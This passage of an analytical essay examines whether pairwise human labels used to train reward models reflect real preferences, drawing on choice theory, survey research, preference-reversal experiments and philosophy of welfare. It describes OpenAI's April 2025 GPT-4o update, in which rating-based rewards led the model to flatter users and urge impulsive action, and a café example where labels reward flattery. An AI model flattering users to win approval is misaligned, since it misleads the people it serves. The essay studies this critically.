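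This is the same arithmetic as for Ana, Bob and Carla and their three colours, with three days in the place of three people. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore treat the random term as a change in what the person wants. At each moment she has a complete ranking, and the probability that she chooses x over y is the total probability of the rankings that put x above y. The rankings can change in any way, but the choice probabilities must satisfy

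P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ z) − P(x ≻ z) ≤ 1

for every three options. The adviser passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 equals 1. Another student's adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. Tversky's definition finds nothing wrong with him, but he breaks the inequality, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1. If A is closer than B nine times in ten, and B closer than C nine times in ten, A must be closer than C at least eight times in ten.

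When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's first experiment, the choices of six participants fell outside the limits, but only one participant's did so by more than chance could explain. The first participant chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60% of the time. Someone who ranks the options that way must rank a above e at least 30% of the time, which is six choices in 20, but this participant chose a over e only three times. Across all such comparisons for this participant, the p-value was 0.34.

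They also ran their own version with 18 unscreened students, three sets of gambles, and 20 choices per pair. Of the 54 resulting data sets, two, both from the same student, broke the limits significantly. The test was reasonably sensitive. In simulations with 1,000 sets of choice probabilities that broke the rule, it detected 77%.

The random term explains only part of the disagreement. Tversky's significance test was also faulty, because the distribution he used doesn't hold when data fall outside limits of this kind. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne kept Tversky's definition, corrected the test, and found only one significant violation. Ranyard and Taylor review six replications in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* and write that the early ones supported Tversky, while more recent research cast doubt on the evidence.

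But passing the test doesn't prove that someone has a ranking at every moment. Tversky's fourth participant said he took the larger prize when two gambles were close and the better odds when they were far apart, a rule that produces cycles. His choices still passed the test of Regenwetter and colleagues, with a p-value of 0.25. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also explain the data. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries to produce cycles. They report that cycles can be the most common pattern of choice among these lotteries, even after considering explanations in which people are transitive but random.

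Even if Regenwetter and colleagues are right about people, this doesn't justify giving each response a single score. The adviser is rational, yet the Bradley–Terry model can't represent her choices. A developer would need to know where she is teaching to predict them.

### What extra noise terms can absorb

Defenders of stable values have a good reply to most evidence of inconsistency. The simple formula assumes the same noise for everyone and everything, and nothing in the underlying idea requires this. Annotators differ in how careful they are, so each can have a reliability parameter like the β that Liu and colleagues describe. Responses differ in how ambiguous they are, so each can have its own level of noise. Thurstone's complete law already allowed for this:

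P(a ≻ b) = Φ((v_a − v_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b² − 2ρσ_aσ_b))

Here σ_a and σ_b are the noise levels of the two responses, and ρ is the correlation between their noise terms. Thurstone pointed out that an observer in a generous mood may judge both specimens more favorably than usual, which makes the correlation positive.

These terms let the model fit a much wider range of probabilities. Suppose that a beats b with probability 0.70 and b beats c with probability 0.70. If the noise is Gaussian, independent and equal for all three, a must beat c with probability 0.85. If b has almost no noise while a and c are equally noisy, the probability falls to 0.77. If b is three times as noisy as the other two, it rises to 0.99. A developer who finds 0.77 can therefore still assume that values are stable.

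Correlated noise also solves the problem of the misprint. Suppose every response has a noise level of 1, and the noise on a and a′ has a correlation of 0.999 because they are almost the same poem. Then 95% of people will pick the corrected copy even if the value gap is only 0.07. Against b, whose noise is independent, the same correction raises the probability of winning only from 0.70 to 0.72.

However, no choice of noise levels or correlations can produce a majority cycle, in which most people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. The noise in Thurstone's law is symmetric, so the response with the higher value wins more than half the time. If a large sample shows a majority cycle, no set of values will fit it.

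Noise also can't represent lasting differences in taste. If each person's answer is an independent draw with a 0.70 chance of a, someone who compares the poems twice will agree with herself 58% of the time (0.49 for choosing a twice plus 0.09 for choosing b twice). If the split instead comes from people having different fixed tastes, everyone will agree with herself every time, but a noise model fitted to one label per person would still predict 58%. Apparent noise may also reflect hidden context, such as an unstated purpose, in which case the score averages over purposes.

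Some influences on labels aren't random. If people habitually click on the first poem, a developer can model this by adding a constant to that poem's score. The developer can treat length in a similar way, but only after deciding that length is not part of what people value.

Estimating each extra term also requires data. Thurstone calculated that a single observer would have to compare at least five specimens in all ten possible pairs, repeating each pair many times, to produce enough proportions to estimate the values, the noise levels and one shared correlation. Preference datasets with one label for most pairs have far too few repeated comparisons for this. A developer can still estimate noise levels by assuming that they depend on features of the text, but the estimates then rest on that assumption.

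Another worry about treating all inconsistency as error is that the error rates required can be very high. Regenwetter and colleagues mention a model of this kind that fitted cyclical data only by assuming error rates above 25%. People who choose repeatedly between the same two gambles often pick each one nearly equally often, and if this is due to mistakes, they get their own preferences wrong almost half the time.

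### Dropping the single scale

Another response to cycles is to stop giving each response a single value. In the general preference model of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, each response gets a list of numbers instead of one score. In the smallest version there are two numbers, (a₁, a₂) for response a and (b₁, b₂) for response b, and the preference score is

s(a ≻ b) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

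The logistic function then turns s into a probability. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, so the two probabilities add up to one. If the second number is 1 for every response, s is a₁ − b₁, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. Larger versions add up several terms of this kind, with weights that depend on the prompt.

This small change allows cycles. If three poems are equally spaced around a circle with a radius of 1, and their coordinates are used as the two numbers, each poem has a preference score of 0.87 against the next one in a given direction. So a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 0.70. Models that read two responses together can also represent cycles, but they need more compute because they have to process every pair, whereas this model processes each response once. Their output may also depend on which response comes first.

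Zhang and colleagues constructed four sets of cyclical comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated ratings, using criteria such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Their model predicted every comparison correctly in each set, while a Bradley–Terry reward model got between 50% and 63% right. Any fixed ranking gets at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so 63% is close to the maximum, although they describe the Bradley–Terry results as little better than guessing. Because they built the cycles themselves, the experiment shows that their model can represent cyclical preferences but doesn't measure how often annotators produce them.

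The results on ordinary data are less clear. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. The general model raised the average score on it from 74.9% to 82.3% when built on a language model with two billion parameters, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with eight billion. RewardBench scores each pair separately, so these gains don't show that the model has found cycles in human preferences.

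Zhang and colleagues also trained a language model with each kind of reward model, and had an AI system compare its responses with those of GPT-4-turbo. With the smaller reward models and the researchers' own training method, the final win rate was 48.3% using the general model and 44.2% using the other. But the general model also led to responses that were a fifth longer, and after a correction for length its win rate was lower, at 37.7% compared with 42.2%.

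If preferences do cycle, it is not obvious what to train a model to do. Zhang and colleagues propose a method that favours responses with a high average preference score against the model's own other responses. If a model writes the three poems on the circle equally often, each poem's win and loss cancel out, and the method leaves the model unchanged.

The general preference model does not assume that a person has an amount of value for poem a. It still assumes that, for a given prompt, each response has fixed numbers and the probability of each answer is fixed before anyone asks the question.

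## Preference as something formed when the question is asked

Many psychologists doubt that people have a ranking in mind before someone asks for one. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, opens with a joke borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. On the random-utility view, an annotator is like the first umpire, because she reads a value that already exists and sometimes misreads it. Slovic thinks people are often more like the third. Simon (2007) recounts that researchers have described preferences as built rather than uncovered.

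If this is true of the goldfish poems, the annotator has no ranking of them until the developer asks, and she then forms one from whatever comes to mind. A better interface or more labels would not uncover an earlier ranking.

### Survey answers that do not last

Some of the earliest evidence comes from political surveys. In 1956, 1958 and 1960, researchers asked the same group of Americans the same policy questions. Converse reports in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that on a typical question about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

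Converse found that people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have predicted less well, since four years leave more time for change than two. The pattern fits a population with two groups, one that always gives the same answer and one that answers at random. This "black and white" model fitted almost perfectly on a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. It fitted the other questions a little less well, and Converse supposed that a few people had really changed their minds on those.

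Let s be the share of people with a fixed view. Under the model, the others match their earlier answer half the time, so the share of matching answers is s + (1 − s)/2. For a typical question this share is 0.65, which gives s = 0.30. Of 100 people, then, 30 match because they have a view, and 35 of the other 70 match by chance. More than half of those who repeat their answer therefore have no view. After a third interview, about 18 people without a view would still have given the same answer every time.

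Political scientists call an answer from someone with no view a non-attitude. Converse found that people who had brought up an issue unprompted gave much steadier answers to the same question about it, so he didn't blame the question wording. Other political scientists did blame the questions, and treated attitudes as stable and answers as imprecise measurements of them, much as random utility does. Smith (1981), who reviews their work in *Nonattitudes*, thinks both sides draw the lines too sharply and sees a continuum between having no attitude and having a fixed one. As Smith reads Converse, even a sincere opinion formed on the spot apparently counts as a non-attitude. Smith is unsure whether the concept also covers people who already had some feeling about the issue but only weak or confused thoughts.

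Smith finds more agreement that people hide their lack of a view. When researchers offered an explicit "don't know" option, the share of people who said they didn't know typically rose by 20 to 25 percentage points. A comparison interface without that option records these people's answers as labels.

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) describe the middle of Smith's continuum. They assume that most people hold conflicting ideas about most political issues and answer from whichever come to mind most readily. Looking back on his 1992 book, Zaller acknowledges that his model overlooks some attitudes that political leaders find harder to shape.

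On this view, the probability that an annotator picks one response over another has no definite value until someone specifies how long she thinks and what she was reading just before. Suppose that 70% of the thoughts the two goldfish poems might bring to her mind favour poem a, and that each thought comes to her independently. If she goes by her first thought, she picks a with probability 0.70. If she goes by the majority of three thoughts, the probability is 0.78, and with eleven thoughts it is 0.92, even though her taste in poetry is the same in every case.

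### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Survey respondents may be vague because the questions are remote from their lives. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used options that were simple and fully described. A typical pair was:

- The P bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. It is worth $3.95 on average.
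- The $ bet, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. It is worth $3.94 on average.

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates looked at pairs like this, chose the bet they would rather play, and marked how strongly they preferred it. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again, one at a time. They imagined owning a ticket to play each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Nobody gambled. If choices and prices both measure how much a student values a bet, he should also set a higher price on the bet he chose.

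Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) later asked a higher price for the $ bet every time they had chosen the P bet over it. The results for six pairs of bets, across all students, were as follows.

| | Higher price for the P bet | Higher price for the $ bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the $ bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

After choosing the P bet, students priced the $ bet higher 83% of the time, but they priced the P bet higher only 6% of the time after choosing the $ bet. They rated their preferences just as strong in the cases they later reversed as in the others, so they weren't indifferent when they chose.

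Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether random error could explain this. They supposed that a student truly prefers the P bet with probability p, which is the same in both tasks, and that he sometimes makes a mistake, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. Call the four cells of the table A, B, C and D, reading across each row in turn. Then, whatever the two error rates are,

p(1 − p) = (AD − BC) / ((A + D) − (B + C))

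The right-hand side comes to 0.295, but p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25. So no amount of error of this kind can produce the students' answers from a single set of preferences. A defender of stable values could assume a bias that raises the price of every $ bet, but would then have to explain why it affects prices and not choices.

In a second experiment, students named the highest price they would pay for a bet instead of the lowest price they would sell it for. They still reversed in about half the cases where they had chosen the P bet.

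In the third experiment, fourteen students played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel, under rules that made honest pricing their best strategy. They made each choice and set each price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. Six of them reversed every time they chose a P bet, and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic include an interview transcript of one student who chose the P bet all three times. He priced it at 400 points each time and the $ bet at 500, 650 and 550. His ranking never changed within either task, so a developer who only repeated the same question would have found him consistent.

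The interviewers showed students how such answers could lose them points. A student who values the $ bet at 550 points should be willing to buy it at that price. He should then agree to swap it for the P bet, which he says he would rather play, and to sell the P bet for 400. He ends up with no bet and 150 fewer points than he started with. Of the eleven students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more did so after hearing this argument. The other two refused to change their answers and insisted that those answers reflected how they felt.

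Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that reversals occur because people choose between bets and price them in different ways. To set a price, a student starts from the amount he could win and lowers it, but not enough for a bet he will probably lose. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point. Slovic describes later studies that support this account. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners, which don't translate directly into a price, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Another study attributed only 10% of reversals to cyclical preferences of the sort Tversky had looked for, and the rest to the difference between choosing and pricing.

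In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found the effect outside the laboratory, among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of bets, 87% of those who chose the P bet set a higher price on the $ bet. According to Slovic, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed a study in 1979 to discredit the finding as applied to economics, and found reversals too. Two later teams eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, a kind of training that annotators comparing poems don't get. The participants may have discovered what they really preferred, or they may have learned a preference from the market.

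### Four kinds of label

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to RLHF in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that developers treat every label as a preference, though many are not, and they distinguish four types of label.

| Type of label | Where it comes from | Proposed test | Proposed handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no view but has to answer | Repeat the item in another session | Exclude it or give it less weight |
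| Constructed preference | She forms a view from whatever stands out | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | She misreads the task, or takes a criterion in an unintended sense | Reverse the order of the responses; compare how groups use the criteria; interview annotators | Fix the task or screen annotators |
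| Genuine preference | She has a real value or taste, though it may be unsettled | Check that her answers hold over time and across wordings, fit her related answers and predict her behaviour | Train on it, and preserve disagreement between people |

One of their examples of a non-attitude is an annotator who scored the same polite reply to "Hello" near the bottom of the scale once and at the top another time. They find no preference that could explain this. Their example of a constructed preference is someone who gave different scores to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on which quality the reader has in mind. Their example of a measurement artifact is someone who gave a middling score to a response that merely repeated the user's words.

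Some measurement artifacts produce consistent answers. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can answer consistently from week to week while judging a different quality. Repeating the question won't reveal this difference, but interviews or statistical comparisons between groups can.

### Validity before aggregation

Much recent research on RLHF concerns how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should first establish whether the labels reflect preferences, because no method of combining them can recover a preference the annotator never had. Suppose 100 annotators have no view about rhyme, and each compares five pairs of a rhymed and an unrhymed poem by clicking at random. About 38 of them will pick the same kind of poem at least four times. A developer who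 tries to respect differences between people by building a personal reward model for each annotator will credit these 38 with a taste in poetry they don't have.

A developer cannot settle validity without deciding how much each person counts, so saying that validity comes "before" aggregation is too strong if it implies that she can. Excluding an annotator's labels removes the influence of someone who may still be affected by what the model writes. Ghafouri and colleagues report that dropping the least consistent annotators can reverse majority judgements of harm. They leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model, and in places they ask only that work on validity accompany work on aggregation.

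### When an annotator picks a in 75% of settings

If an annotator picks poem a in 75% of settings, her answers could be read as a weak preference for it, which the Bradley–Terry model represents as a score gap of 1.10. On this reading, perhaps a developer needn't care where the preference comes from. Ghafouri and colleagues consider it defensible to train on such labels if her answers vary because she weighs legitimate considerations differently in different contexts. But they hold that this reading can't cover non-attitudes, where there is no preference to reveal, or answers that vary with features the model shouldn't learn, such as wording and order.

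Suppose, for example, that an annotator always clicks on the first of two poems. She picks poem a 75% of the time if the interface shows it first in 75% of comparisons, but only 25% of the time if the developer shows poem b first that often instead. It would be a mistake to call the 75% rate a weak preference for a, but as with Sen's dinner guest, her choices alone can't show that a poem's position is no reason to prefer it.

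Non-attitudes are less of a problem for random utility. If someone without a view clicks at random, the model gives both poems the same score, which is a fair prediction of her next click. But the model would also give them the same score if she had read them closely and found them equally good. In that case the developer would have some reason to think either poem would satisfy her, which random clicks don't provide.

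The repeat test does not easily distinguish a weak preference from no preference. In Ghafouri and colleagues' formal model, a person with a real preference gives the same answer nearly every time, while agreement of about 50% suggests non-attitudes. But someone who picks the response she prefers 75% of the time, independently on each occasion, agrees with herself on only 62.5% of repeated pairs (0.75² + 0.25²). A developer would need about 120 repeated pairs from the same annotator to distinguish that rate reliably from 50%.

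Ghafouri and colleagues sorted their own examples of repeated items by judging from the content whether anyone could plausibly have a preference, rather than by using the tests. All the examples had failed the repeat test, because the same annotator had scored each response very differently on different occasions. They classed all the inconsistent scores for greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Of the four cases with political or moral content, they classed three as constructed preferences, one as a genuine but unsettled preference, and none as non-attitudes, although Converse's evidence for non-attitudes comes from questions of public policy. They acknowledge that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical in a person's answers.

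### Inattention and cost

A simpler explanation is that annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and answer reliably on clear-cut items, and that it varies with the wording and type of content. A few careless annotators are therefore unlikely to be responsible. But attention can also vary with content, and someone who passes the checks may still skim a greeting because it contains little to judge.

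Another objection is that repeating and rewording items costs too much. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that testing everything would be expensive, but they argue that a small set of repeated items would still be informative. They say it is an open question how little testing would be enough. If a developer spends 5,000 of 100,000 labels on repeats, it can estimate the overall rate of agreement to within about 1.4 percentage points. But with 200 annotators, that is only 25 repeats each, and it takes about 120 to tell whether one annotator has a weak preference or none. A small check can identify the kinds of prompt that produce unstable labels, but it isn't enough to decide which annotators to drop.

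### Two texts and a question about policy

Converse found that answers to his questions became less stable as the subject became more remote, from jobs to foreign aid. Comparing two poems is quite different from answering them, because the annotator has both poems in front of her. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses can be more direct, and that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They are more concerned about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support. Comparing two concrete texts can still raise an abstract question like these. If one answer about immigration lists arguments on both sides and the other takes a position, the annotator has to decide how a language model should handle politics, which she may never have considered.

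The experiment with bets shows that people's preferences can reverse even when the options are concrete. But those reversals appeared when the experimenters changed the task, and a developer who collects only pairwise choices keeps the task the same. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that pairwise labels are random, but more reason to doubt that another method would produce the same ranking.

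The students in the experiment set prices, so it didn't directly test scores out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues cite it as evidence that people can choose one option and rate the other higher on a numerical scale, but Lichtenstein and Slovic had found in earlier work that ratings of a bet's attractiveness depend mainly on the probabilities, as choices do. Ghafouri and colleagues' own data consist of scores for single responses and single prompts, so they don't directly test pairwise labels.

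### Whether a preference formed on the spot is the person's own

Nobody has a view of two new poems before reading them, so every honest label on new text is a fresh judgement. It would be strange to disqualify it for that. A diner who chooses from an unfamiliar menu also decides on the spot, and we don't usually doubt that the choice is hers. Ghafouri and colleagues allow that constructed preferences may be real in the moment and contain some information about what the annotator cares about. Someone who has disliked couplets since school will probably form the same preference for poem b each time she sees the pair.

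The difficulty arises when another reasonable way of asking would have produced the opposite answer. The student who chose the P bet but set a higher price on the $ bet was apparently sincere both times. If one developer trained a model on his choices and another trained one on his prices, both could claim to follow his preferences, but the models would recommend different bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic don't call such a person irrational, because his shortcuts save effort and may usually lead to only small losses.

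The developers could try to settle the matter by asking him to think again. Nine of the eleven students in the interviews changed an answer. But the interviewer became more and more directive when a student was unwilling to change, so some of the revised answers may also have depended on how the interviewer asked.

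## Preference as considered judgement

Asking a student to reconsider his bets makes sense only if his second thoughts reflect his preference better than his first. Many philosophers and economists believe they do, because they take a preference to be a judgement about which option is better all things considered. A person's choice may not reflect that judgement if she is in a hurry, has a fact wrong, or has noticed only part of what matters to her.

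The goldfish poems are a poor test of this view, because a reader can hardly be misinformed about them. Suppose a user describes her plan to leave her job and open a café, includes a budget, and asks a language model for feedback. Response a calls the plan inspired and urges her to resign. Response b correctly warns that the budget leaves out staff wages and that her savings will run out in the fourth month. But the user enjoys the praise, assumes that b gets her figures wrong, and picks a.

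### Hausman's definition

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a "total subjective comparative evaluation". By this definition, Jill prefers x to y if she ranks x above y after considering everything she thinks bears on their value. The evaluation is comparative because it ranks options, whereas Jill can want two incompatible things without ranking either above the other. It is subjective because Jill decides what bears on the ranking, and total because it covers everything she considers relevant, including her moral commitments.

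Sen's tea guest based his choice on what he believed about the house. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman, 2023) argues more generally that nobody can infer preferences from choices without information about beliefs. The user with the café plan may want above all to hear about any flaw in it, yet pick response a because she believes the plan has none.

Hausman also separates preferring an option from thinking it better for oneself. In his example, Abigail hopes the Republicans will win back the Senate, although she knows the result won't affect her interests. Similarly, an annotator may prefer that language models tell the truth even when a lie would make her happier.

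The definition is very demanding if taken literally. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on what he had for dinner, whether he is on a diet, and whether the ice cream will drip on his suit. Hausman therefore argues that a ranking can hold in every context only if the options are complete states of the world, and nobody can rank all of those. He treats complete and consistent preferences as an idealisation that works fairly well for a few familiar options, such as a shortlist of cars. An annotator who compares two replies to a stranger's café plan has only two options, but she knows little about the consequences of either.

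### Full information and clear thinking

Thinking carefully about the responses won't give the user a fact she is missing. She could spend an hour comparing them, weigh everything she considers relevant, and still pick a because she trusts her budget. By Hausman's definition, she would then prefer a.

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's actual preferences, which show in what they do and say, from their informed preferences, which they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. As a utilitarian, he needed to know which preferences a moral theory should count. His essay "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour" appears in Sen and Williams's (1982) collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*.

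The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler apply a similar standard in *Nudge*, their 2008 book on steering people towards better choices. They call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The café owner may fall short on all four counts. She skimmed the warning, doesn't know what staff cost, hasn't worked out her cash flow month by month, and couldn't resist the compliment.

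The estimate depends on which standard the developer picks. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators pick a at first reading. After they spend an hour on whatever they think is relevant, 50 pick it. After an accountant confirms that the wages are missing, only 20 do. The people, the prompt and the responses are the same, but the Bradley–Terry score gap in favour of a falls from 0.41 to zero and then to −1.39. The language model would learn to flatter if its reward model were fitted to the labels from the first reading, and to warn if it were fitted to those collected after the accountant's visit.

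### Six goals for a model

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things a developer might want an AI system to follow. They lead to different judgements of the café plan.

| What the model follows | Response favoured | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions: what she literally asks for | Neither, since both give an opinion | She asks only for encouragement |
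| Expressed intentions: what she means by asking | b, if she is deciding whether to resign | She has already resigned and wants moral support |
| Revealed preferences: what her behaviour shows she prefers | a | She clicks on b |
| Informed preferences: what she would want if rational and informed | b, if she would want to know about the wages | She knows about them and still wants praise |
| Interests: what is objectively best for her | b, because it protects her savings | Losing confidence would hurt her more than losing the money |
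| Values: what the model morally ought to do, as she or her society sees it | b, if honesty counts for a lot | Her society puts kindness first |

Four of the six favour b in the original story, but small changes to the story make them disagree. Suppose the user knows the café will fail and wants to enjoy one evening of praise before she resigns anyway. She then has an informed preference for a, although b is still better for her. Gabriel makes the general point using David Hume's view of reason, which allows that someone can be fully informed and reason perfectly about means while pursuing an end that harms her or others. Other philosophers hold that a rational person must also have worthwhile ends, so nobody could rationally devote her life to counting blades of grass. Gabriel replies that people disagree about which ends are worthwhile, and about whether rationality covers ends at all.

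Interests and values can diverge too. Suppose the user wants a forecast to show her aunt, who may lend her the money. An overly optimistic forecast might serve the user's interests, since the aunt would bear much of any loss, but it would deceive the aunt. Gabriel's example is theft, which may benefit the thief even though he isn't entitled to steal.

Gabriel objects to following revealed preferences for three reasons. People choose things that harm them, some of their preferences concern how others should live, and people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less. On the last point he quotes Sen, who observed that a person with a life of misfortune may be more easily reconciled to deprivation. Someone who has only ever received vague replies from officials might rate a vague answer about her benefits highly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus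 that revealed preferences are not enough to align AI systems with people's values.

Gabriel concludes that AI should follow moral principles, and that people with different beliefs would have to choose those principles by a fair process. That may well be right, but it is a different task from estimating P(a ≻ b | x). A developer can use that probability to describe people's choices or their informed preferences, but if she trains on what is good for the user, or on what is honest, she is no longer estimating what anyone prefers.

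### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI trains on several signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and consistent with its published rules for model behaviour. It believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour more agreeable responses.

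Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. In tests of this kind, the company looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

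The episode shows that a model can get immediate approval from users and still fail by the standards of the company that built it. It is weaker evidence that users would have changed their minds. The considered judgement came from OpenAI and its testers, and neither post reports that anyone later asked the test users whether they stood by their ratings. OpenAI also gave no figures for how much users had liked the update. It is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the failure, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and offered its explanation only as an early assessment.

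Ratings can mislead a developer even when users have made no mistake. Suppose that half of all café plans are sound. If a model praises every plan, a plan it has praised still has a 50% chance of being sound, so the user learns nothing from the praise. If it praises 90% of the sound plans and 10% of the others, a plan it has praised has a 90% chance of being sound. A user can enjoy praise for her own plan more than criticism and still prefer, on reflection, a model whose praise is informative. Her rating of one response doesn't capture this preference, which concerns how the model treats all plans.

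Asking about satisfaction later would catch some of what immediate ratings miss, but it would leave out users who had stopped using the model. Suppose 100 users follow flattering advice, and 40 stop using the model when their cafés fail. If 45 of the remaining 60 say they are satisfied, the developer records 75% satisfaction, although only 45% of the original group said so. Some of the 45 may also have lowered their expectations, as Sen's example suggests. To compare approval with later judgement, a researcher would have to follow everyone who gave a rating, including those who left.

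### What remains when the errors are gone

"Preference purification" is Hausman's term for trying to recover what people would prefer without their mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that there may be nothing to recover. They think economists who attempt this picture a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty shell of ordinary human psychology, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent.

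One of their examples comes from an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students received a mug and said what price they would sell it for. Others said how much money they would take instead of a mug. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money, but the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the others. Already owning a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but the experiment doesn't show whether the sellers valued the mug too highly or the others valued it too little.

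Infante and colleagues give the example of Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still be unable to tell which is better overall, because there is no formula for trading health against pleasure. If he then takes whichever is more prominent, he breaks no rule of reasoning.

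Infante and colleagues argue that if rationality required a person to rank the two, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, arbitrarily if necessary, and we would have no reason to attribute that ranking to Joe. Hausman himself doesn't claim that sound reasoning always produces a ranking.

The same can happen when people compare language model responses. Suppose two replies to the café owner both mention the missing wages, but one opens with them and the other opens with what is good about the plan. An annotator who knows all the facts still has to weigh directness against encouragement. If she tends to pick whichever reply she reads first, more information and better reasoning may not change that. She may then have no informed preference between these two replies, even if she clearly has one between the flattering response and the accurate one.

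Reflection can make a person's preferences consistent without showing that they are right. The statistician Leonard Savage considered two hypothetical choices. In the first, he preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, he preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violated the axioms of his own theory of rational choice.

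Savage then imagined each gamble as a draw from the same 100 lottery tickets, and saw that 89 of the tickets made no difference to either choice. Both choices came down to whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2.5 million. He wouldn't, so he reversed his second answer and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they point out that Savage used a third way of putting the question to decide between the other two. A different series of reflections might have led him to reverse his first answer instead.

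They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest, and it is reasonable to assume that they would rather pay less. Price ranks the tariffs independently of anyone's judgement. The case is similar when two responses differ only in whether they add up the budget correctly. The objection matters most for tone, emphasis and style, where facts alone don't settle which response is better.

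### Whose reflection counts

Hausman replied to the critique in 2016. According to *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2022), he agrees that nobody has an inner rational agent but denies that preference purification needs one. He imagines a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, occasionally goes on them and regrets them afterwards. He argues that we can tell from these facts that she would choose fruit over cake if she were rational, even if we know nothing about how an ideal reasoner works.

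In their rejoinder *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) return to Joe and add details that make the case less obvious. Joe also values small pleasures, and he thinks that people can be too attached to their resolutions. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he would also have regretted having to settle for fruit if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria. If asked which of these moods reflects his true self, Joe may answer differently depending on whether he is hungry.

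Whoever decides when to ask for a preference may therefore also decide the answer. The café owner might favour the flattering response on the evening she reads it, the accurate one when she meets her bank manager, and the flattering one again on opening day, when she feels proud. A developer who counts only the meeting with the bank manager as adequate reflection is choosing among her judgements for the developer's own, perhaps good, reasons. OpenAI wrote of its users' ratings that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". This is a fair description of a company's duty, but it also lets the company decide which ratings users didn't really mean.

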